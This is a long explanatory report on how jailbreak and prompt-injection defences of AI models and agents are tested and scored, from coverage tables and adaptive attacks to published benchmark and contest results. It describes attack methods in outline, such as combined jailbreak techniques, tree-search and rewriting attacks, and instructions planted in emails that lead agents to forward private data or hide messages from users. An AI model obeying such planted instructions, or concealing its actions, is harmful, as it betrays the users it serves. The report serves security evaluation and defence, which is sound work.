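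Scoring can also be circular when a system searches with the same taxonomy that researchers use to score it. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis used a separate model to label every successful injection, with the source system hidden. AutoPI still covered the most techniques when they compared equal numbers of successes, but by a smaller margin, averaging 22.9 against 20.4 for the closest rival, PIMiner. They also measured how much the texts differed without using the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of that measure and beat it on the other.

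### Do new types of attack keep turning up?

Testers can also plot the number of attack types they have found against the number of attempts. If the line is still rising, there are probably more to find. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), the number of combinations of risk and strategy kept growing as the system generated more attacks. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), by contrast, the number of types levelled off at four. Making the search five times larger added none, although the total number of attacks rose from 10 to 54.

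Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see, and software testers have borrowed their methods. One is the Good-Turing estimate, which gives the chance that the next find will be a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of finds. If 200 successful attacks include six types that each appeared once, that chance is about 3 per cent. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) draws on this work.

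Like the limit on harm that Kaur describes, the estimate holds only if later attacks come from the same source as the earlier ones. A different search can find much more. When Damianakis and Psounis limited AutoPI to reworking AgentDojo's own injection, it found 20 techniques that worked against Qwen3.6-35B, all within the first hundred attempts per scenario. Hundreds more attempts added none. The sweep through the taxonomy had found 24 techniques by its hundredth attempt and 31 by its 529th. The first search levelled off because it had no new kinds of attack left to try, although the model still had other weaknesses.

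### A coverage table with reasons

A single percentage shows none of these choices. A report can instead mark each attack class as tested, partly tested, not tested or not applicable, and give the reason. The table below does this for part of the email assistant example.

| Attack class | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing messages through an attached document | Tested | An automated search tried up to 50 versions of the document in each of 40 tasks |
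| Stealing messages through the text of one email | Partly tested | The testers sent 200 fixed emails but did not revise the ones that failed |
| Running up computing costs through emails | Not tested | An outsider could do this, but the testers looked only at theft of messages |
| Changing the model itself | Not applicable | The attacker is an outsider who can only send email, and only the developer's staff can change the model |

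The report should also say how much testing each entry requires, as Iyer and colleagues do with their five-method rule. Results belong in a separate column or table, because "tested" doesn't mean "secure". Similarly, the map that He and colleagues' system produces gives failed attempts their own label and doesn't count them as proof of security.

Labelling an attack class "not applicable" needs the strongest reason, because it removes the class from the total that coverage is measured against. In the table, the testers fully tested one of three applicable classes. If they relabelled the attack on computing costs "not applicable" because theft was their only concern, coverage would rise from 33 to 50 per cent without further testing. The label is justified only if an attacker cannot carry out the attack on this system. For example, instructions hidden in images are not applicable to an assistant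 that can't read images, but they become "not tested" as soon as a customer can turn image reading on.

Difficulty isn't a good enough reason to exclude a cell either. Iyer and colleagues found no attacks for five of their 24 cells, two of which would require an attacker to beat two defences at once. They kept all five in the total because such attacks are still possible.

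## How do evaluators choose and justify methods for testing jailbreaks?

Readers learn little from the word "tested" in a coverage table unless the report also names the test method and the attacker that method represents. Most jailbreak tests use one or more of five methods.

| Method | Attacker it stands for | What it shows if every attack fails | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Someone who copies jailbreaks from the internet | The model resists these prompts as written | Reworded prompts and anything newer than the set |
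| Static techniques in combination | Someone who builds new prompts from known tricks but doesn't learn from refusals | Attacks that are easy to assemble rarely work | Attacks that depend on how the target responds |
| Automated adaptive search | Someone with software that revises each prompt after seeing the response | This program found nothing within its budget | Ideas outside the program's repertoire |
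| Expert testers | A skilled and patient attacker | These people found nothing in the time they had | Approaches outside their experience |
| Public contest or bounty | A crowd of mixed skill, working for a reward | Nobody who took part submitted a working attack | People who weren't tempted by the prize or kept their attack secret |

A weak method is good enough to show that safeguards fail, but testers need stronger ones to argue that a model is secure.

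Fixed sets of jailbreak prompts lose their value fastest. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect public prompts copied word for word to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The technique behind a prompt often still works in a new one, so the researchers break known jailbreaks into parts and recombine them.

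Results from expert testers depend heavily on how long they work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work with developers, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. His team still broke every system it tested. The time varied by subject, from 10 minutes for other harmful content to about 5 hours for biological misuse. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, reports that a determined expert would need weeks to jailbreak OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If that is right, two days of expert testing would probably find nothing even if a jailbreak exists.

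### The adaptive-attack rule

The rule that testers should know the defence and adjust their attacks to it comes from image recognition research on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies them. Many proposed defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes ten detection methods that all failed against such attacks. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference were later found to share one weakness, and all seven failed too.

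*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. The paper also recommends counting an input as broken if any of the attacks works on it. If three attacks each break a different tenth of the inputs, the best single attack succeeds on 10 per cent, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 30 per cent.

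Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this into general guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so an old attack may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to security. For example, some defences hide the signal that an attack program uses to find inputs that fool the model. The program then fails, but those inputs still exist, and an attacker could still find them by searching another way. They therefore consider tests with non-adaptive attacks, which aren't tailored to the defence being tested, to be "of very limited utility".

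Evaluators also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but a determined attacker may find one quickly.

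Most researchers adopted the rule of testing defences with adaptive attacks, but published defences could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked 13 recent defences, most of which had been tested this way, and broke all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

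One common fault was to reuse an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Readers of a report that calls an attack "adaptive" therefore need to know what the testers changed and why. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers on attacks contributed to the fault, because they usually showed only the final, successful version and not the failed attempts before it. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences.

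*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some added protective instructions to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks. Others used filters, or checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

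Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, and using the best to improve the next round. The team ran this loop in four ways: following signals inside the model, training an attacking model on its own successes, having a language model rewrite promising attempts, and using people. For each defence, the team chose the approach it thought most likely to work. Software did most of the searching, which partly answers the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but people still had to fit the search to the defence.

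Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection. Of the jailbreak defences, a protective prompt called RPO let through 98 per cent of attacks from the trained attacker, and a training method called Circuit Breakers let through all of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a prompt injection defence, fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The most resistant filter failed 71 per cent of the time.

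Knowing the design of another defence, MELON, raised the search's success rate from 76 per cent to 95 per cent.

The human attacks came from a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset used to compare people with automated search, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and people succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A challenge counted as beaten if any participant beat it, so the human figure doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the software. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, which may have discouraged longer ones.

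Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how long a commercial model with several layers of protection would resist attack, though they report that their attacks got past combinations of filters.

Gleave offers a reason to expect better results from such models. For years he thought attackers would always win, but he now thinks defenders can have the advantage when the attacker wants detailed harmful help over several turns. An attacker only has to change one label to fool an image classifier, but to get useful help with a weapon, they have to make the model interpret the request correctly and keep answering for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. This is a good argument that jailbreaks can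 be made difficult, but adaptive tests are still needed to measure how difficult.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's leaderboard deliberately uses static attacks. It accompanies the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which a model should resist known or easily found jailbreaks built from a published list of techniques. A model that fails lacks protections that other developers already use, but passing doesn't mean that a model is secure.

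Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 techniques:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document.
- 21 additions make the attack more persuasive, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations disguise the content, for example by encoding it.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

Even with at most one transformation per attack, these parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly. The red-teamer chose the other parts from experience but did not tailor them to any model. Gleave says almost none of the techniques work alone.

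The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that stated no bad intention, and half were plainly harmful. To save money, they ran each attack on 8 requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same threshold, and tried those that passed on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75 per cent.

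| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 if one exists |

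Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. But on the two weaker models, both sets had their highest success rates in much the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new kinds. The expert was limited to the same 67 techniques as the random attacks, so the test couldn't show what that person would have found without this restriction.

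The low costs also need careful interpretation because they are average spending per jailbreak found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be variations on the same trick. After allowing for this, Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, compared with $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that failed in the other domains. Gleave says this is because developers started with biology and made their voluntary commitments there first. It is also easier to tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones in biology than in chemistry. Testing only biology would have made all four models look equally strong.

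Timm and colleagues used an automated judge that counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied, addressed the attacker's goal and contained enough of the harmful content. They tested the judge against 600 answers labelled by people. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If those misses are spread evenly over requests, an attack has to work on about 98 per cent of requests for the judge to record 75 per cent, so attacks that work on 80 or 90 per cent could go uncounted. These misses probably don't explain the gap between the models, though, because the labelled answers included 200 from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and after review people found no successful jailbreaks among them.

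Timm and colleagues say FAR.AI excluded adaptive methods because of their cost. Each adaptive attack needs its own search against a live model, which is affordable for a handful of prompts but not for a large set of attacks across all 360 requests. They plan to add adaptive methods later.

This choice does not weaken the findings for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed an easy test. It matters much more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, because the test left out adaptive methods, which were the most likely to find a weakness in them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The random sample was also tiny, so many of the 100 million combinations could still work even if every sampled attack failed.

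### Single messages and conversations

A model's rank can depend on the test method. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared how 15 closed models responded to 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt during the conversation. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and could benefit from evidence that models need extra protection.

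Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, and multi-turn attacks 24.68 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.10 and 73.35 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more vulnerable to single prompts, at about 34 per cent, than to multi-turn attacks, at 7.89 per cent, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two rates, with the multi-turn rate higher for five and lower for three. A buyer would therefore rank Nova 2 Lite well below GPT-5.4 on single-turn scores alone, but well above it on multi-turn scores alone.

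Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a fall in its multi-turn rate from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. If a report names the model but not the setting, the rate it gives could be wrong by a factor of about two for some customers.

The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different collections of attacks, so the number of turns may not be the only cause of the gaps between their results. Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts, took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and tested models without the filters that a finished product might have. Each conversation contained about five attacks on average, and attacks from the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. The results are good evidence that one kind of test can't replace the other, but weaker evidence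 of how often any of these models would fail in use.

An attack is adaptive if the attacker changes it in response to the target's answers, however many turns it has. FAR.AI's follow-up messages are static because the testers wrote them before seeing any answer. An attack that sends only one message per conversation is still adaptive if the attacker rewrites that message after each refusal.

### The HackAgent study

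The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 added later. The institute used HackAgent, its own open-source software, to test 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech and fraud to cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored open-weight model served as the attacker.

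The institute used four families of attack. TAP builds a tree of possible prompts and keeps only the promising branches. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. PAP rewrites the request once using a persuasion technique, with no feedback from the target. H4RM3L applies six fixed disguises or framings, such as an encoding or a role-play.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
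|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L (fixed disguises) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

A fast automated scorer picked out apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies then judged them. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 total comes from only two attack families, TAP and PAP, so it isn't comparable with the other totals. On those two families, the combined rates were 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1.

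The newest model did worst, but the institute had switched to a different attacking model before testing it. A stronger attacker could explain part of the difference. The institute doubts that this explains the whole difference, because Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under TAP, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. It trusts the direction of the change more than its size, and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

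The choice of judges also affected the results. One of the five judges confirmed only 20 per cent of the answers it saw, while the most lenient confirmed 66.5 per cent. Fable 5 had the lowest rate whether one vote or all five were required, but its rate fell from 4.45 per cent with one vote to 0.82 per cent with all five. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when the threshold was one or two votes.

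Fable 5 also gave no answer more often than the other models. It responded to 56.1 per cent of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 9.74 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 10.13 per cent against Opus 4.8. The institute concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not answering.

That is a useful finding about the model, but the blank responses still matter when judging the whole system. If a filter blocked those attempts, the attacker got nothing. The adjusted rate gives a better idea of what could happen if someone got past the filter or the developer relaxed it.

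Nasr and colleagues would not call the HackAgent tests fully adaptive. They name TAP as an example of a generic method that researchers run on small budgets without fitting it to the defence. HackAgent's searches responded to what the target wrote, but nobody designed them around Anthropic's safeguards. The attack success rates are probably lower than a well-informed attacker would achieve. They also exclude any successes that the first scorer missed, because the panel never saw them.

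### Why Fable 5 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while the Italian institute confirmed 620 harmful answers from it. Both results can be right because the tests differed in three ways.

FAR.AI used static attacks, while the institute relied mainly on search. Two search methods, TAP and PAIR, produced 570 of the 620 harmful answers in the institute's tests. Its static attacks, which used fixed disguises, produced 17 from almost 47,000 attempts. So the institute's static attacks also had very little success against Fable 5, although they were simpler than the combinations FAR.AI used.

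The requests also differed. FAR.AI asked only about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, where Anthropic's protections are strongest. When the testers sent those requests to Fable 5 without a jailbreak, the service rejected all of them before the model produced any text. Most of the institute's successes were in other areas. The largest group, 182, was in a category covering insults, hate speech and discrimination, and another 107 involved subjects such as medical and financial advice or psychological manipulation. Only six were about cybersecurity. The institute had no separate category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so its totals don't show whether any of the other answers involved them.

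FAR.AI and the institute also defined success very differently. FAR.AI required a single attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests in a domain. The institute counted every harmful answer, even if the prompt that produced it would not have worked on any other request. An attack with a 5 per cent success rate would have worked on about four of FAR.AI's 72 requests and would usually have been eliminated at the first stage. Over 7,826 requests, the same rate gives almost 400 harmful answers.

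The two definitions suit different harms. Someone planning a biological attack needs many correct answers, so a reusable jailbreak is the main worry. For that reason, Davies similarly defines a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. By contrast, a single answer that encourages self-harm can be enough to cause harm.

Across the two studies, Fable 5 resisted reusable static attacks in the most dangerous domains but still gave some harmful answers when software searched for a separate prompt for each request. Neither study used adaptive search, with knowledge of Anthropic's filters, to look for a universal jailbreak in chemistry or biology, which a well-resourced attacker would probably try.

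### What a sound justification states

Evaluators should specify the attacker their method represents. "Automated red teaming" describes only a tool, which many different people could use. The Italian institute specifies an outsider who uses the ordinary service and sees only the text it returns. FAR.AI assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's own toolkit, so its dollar figures can be used to rank models but not to predict what an attacker without that toolkit would spend.

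Evaluators should also report what the testers knew about the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. Testers without this information may fairly represent ordinary users, but not someone who has studied the system for months or obtained inside information.

Evaluators need to measure the testing budget in units that fit the method, such as prompts per request for a search, hours per person for experts, or prize money and number of participants for a contest. A larger budget for the same method may add little. In the HackAgent tests, TAP found far fewer new successes at its third step than at its first, though a different search might have found more.

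Testers should decide before they begin when they will stop. Otherwise they can stop after a few failed attacks and report that the model resisted, or keep going until an attack works and report that the model was jailbroken. Either report could be true and still mislead readers about how hard the model is to jailbreak. If testing stops for another reason, the report should give that reason. The Italian institute, for example, reports that a software fault ended the PAIR tests of Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories, and it treats the total as a minimum.

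The report also has to explain why the testers did not use stronger methods. This is easy for Grok 4.5, because hundreds of static attacks had already worked. FAR.AI's explanation is only partly convincing for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed. Cost is a good reason not to run adaptive searches across the whole test, but Timm and colleagues say a search on a handful of prompts was affordable. FAR.AI could have run one against these two models and published the results separately from the ranking.

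## How are prompt injection attacks on AI agents tested?

In a prompt injection attack on an agent, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent takes an action the user didn't want, such as forwarding a private file. The user is the victim, whereas in the jailbreak tests by FAR.AI and the Italian institute, the user was the attacker and succeeded if the model wrote something harmful.

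Testers can't judge whether a prompt injection attack succeeded just by reading the agent's answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary and the marking both look ordinary, and the action is harmful only because the user needed to see that message.

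A model that resists attacks from its own users may still follow instructions in outside material. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks through chat worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in outside content. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, explains that attackers can disguise instructions as data because an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the outside data as one combined input.

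### How a test works

To test the email assistant from the earlier example, testers would take six steps:

1. Build a working environment, such as a trial mailbox with tools for searching, reading and sending messages.
2. Give the assistant a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages.
3. Choose a goal for the attacker, such as getting a private message sent to an outside address.
4. Plant an instruction that serves this goal in an email the assistant will read during its task.
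5. Let the assistant run, then check the final state of the mailbox to see whether the private text went out.
6. Check whether the assistant also wrote the summary.

A program can do the fifth step, so the result doesn't depend on how the assistant describes its own work. But some attacks are meant to mislead the user, and checking the mailbox alone won't show whether the summary left something out. So in 32 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used both a program to check the agent's actions and a language model to score its final reply.

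InjecAgent, an early benchmark from 2024, covers only part of this procedure. It gives the agent a prepared tool response containing an attacker's instruction and checks whether the agent follows it. The tools have no working environment behind them, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the user's task.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published the same year, has all six parts. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat system and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a user's task and encounters data designed to make it complete the attacker's task.

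Newer tests cover more kinds of agent. Dziemian and colleagues compared their benchmark with eight earlier ones. Two of the eight tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and none tested coding agents or required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

### The CAISI hijacking study

In January 2025, CAISI published a study that used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on that benchmark. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding scenarios, including three kinds of attacker goal that AgentDojo lacked: running a malicious program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions in all three.

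The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks specifically for this model. The strongest existing attack had worked 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81 per cent. The team developed its attacks on a random sample of workspace tasks and measured them on other tasks it had set aside, so that no attack was scored on the tasks used to tune it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the system the agent works in.

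CAISI also tried each of five attacker goals 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. Because a model's output varies, an attack that fails once may work the next time. If an outsider can easily send 25 emails, the higher figure is more realistic.

The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average is a poor measure of the danger. In CAISI's breakdown, the agent often ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the user's computer. It stole files less often, but each theft would do far more damage than a harmless email.

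A similar gap between general and targeted attacks appeared in August 2026. Anthropic had hired an outside firm to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that replaces approval prompts with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, so the rate is uncertain.

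### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Gray Swan, a US company that tests models for AI developers, ran a month-long public competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

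In some attacks, the user was the attacker, for example trying to get another patient's records from a medical assistant. These direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, which were injected through outside data. For forbidden actions, the gap was wider, at 4.2 against 36.8 per cent. Participants chose which attacks to try, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories that included both types.

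Zou and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, calculated by dividing successes by user sessions. A session could include several attempts, so the rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4 per cent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Readers need to know whether a report counts sessions or attempts before they compare its rate with another.

Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Zou and colleagues ran them against 19 models. The attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, when each scenario was attacked once, and in close to 100 per cent for most models when each was attacked ten times.

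The strongest models soon did so well on ART that it could no longer show which of them was more secure. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's failure rate as 0.1 per cent on one attempt and near zero after 100. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that a newer benchmark replaced ART because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

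### Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark

The newer benchmark came from a contest on indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

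An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that undetected attacks are the ones that do real damage at scale. This rule considerably lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but gave no sign of it in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the share was less than a quarter. The higher rates, which count every harmful action, are more useful to a developer worried about an agent deleting files, because the user loses the files even if the agent reports the deletion.

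Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less. But more skilled attackers might do better than the participants, and the number of successful attacks was still rising steadily when the contest ended.

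The number of successes also overstates how many different attacks participants found. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated.

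Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were the most widely effective, succeeding 44 to 81 per cent of the time against the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked against Opus 4.5. Reusing attacks developed on a weak model will therefore tend to make a strong one look safer than it is.

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark from the contest's successful attacks. The version Anthropic used in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries.

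| Model | Developer | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

On a single try, the rates were 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the benchmark.

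Anthropic proposed the contest and published these scores itself, so readers have reason to want scores from another source too. Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the contest attacks that worked on that developer's models and on open-weight models, so that the developer can train defences against them. Gray Swan keeps the remaining attacks for evaluation, but this offers only partial protection, as with the secret MLCommons attacks.

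Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for each model, and in December 2026 it listed scores on version 2.0 of the benchmark. The company keeps the test items private. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also ran a new injection contest in October and November 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week.

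### Usefulness and resistance

Most evaluations check both whether the agent followed the planted instruction and whether its response was still useful, according to *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026). They check both because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but be useless.

Suppose the email assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks when nobody is attacking it, and 20 of 100 attacks succeed. The developer adds a filter that deletes any message containing an instruction. Only 2 attacks now succeed, but the assistant completes 60 tasks instead of 90, because the filter also deletes many emails from colleagues. A report that gave only the drop in successful attacks from 20 to 2 would make the filter look like a clear improvement.

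The test tasks have to include some that depend on instructions in outside material, such as "follow the steps in the attached guide". Otherwise, the filter would seem to have no drawbacks. Testers should also measure how many tasks the agent completes while under attack. If the agent stops working whenever it detects an injection, the user's data may be safe, but any outsider can halt the agent by sending it an email that contains one.

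Published figures for a defence can be hard to combine. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attacks succeeded against it on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately. Because this compares two defences, it doesn't measure how much usefulness the agents lost compared with having no defence.

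A weak agent can also seem resistant because it can't do what the attacker wants. One of CAISI's five goals required the agent to email five files, delete them and send a ransom demand. An agent that often fails at long tasks may fail at this one even if it tries to obey. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the same steps as an ordinary user request in a trial environment.

### Are the test environments too simple?

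PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, argues in *FrontierBreach* that existing benchmarks use simplified scenarios and outdated attacks. Its own benchmark plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 per cent of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2, about four percentage points each way, are too wide to rank those two models.

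Claude Opus 5 also scored 10.0 per cent on FrontierBreach, five times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. This supports the claim that the older tests miss something, but FrontierBreach changed both the tasks and the attacks, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. CAISI's study separates the two better because it used new attacks in the same simple environment, which raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent. Outdated attacks alone can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

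Attacks can succeed less often in more realistic tests. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time in coding scenarios and 4.82 per cent in other scenarios where agents used tools. The coding scenarios were the most realistic because the researchers built them from records of real coding sessions. The researchers suspect that the models resisted better in these scenarios because the records resembled the models' safety training. If so, an artificial environment could make an agent look more vulnerable than it would be in use.

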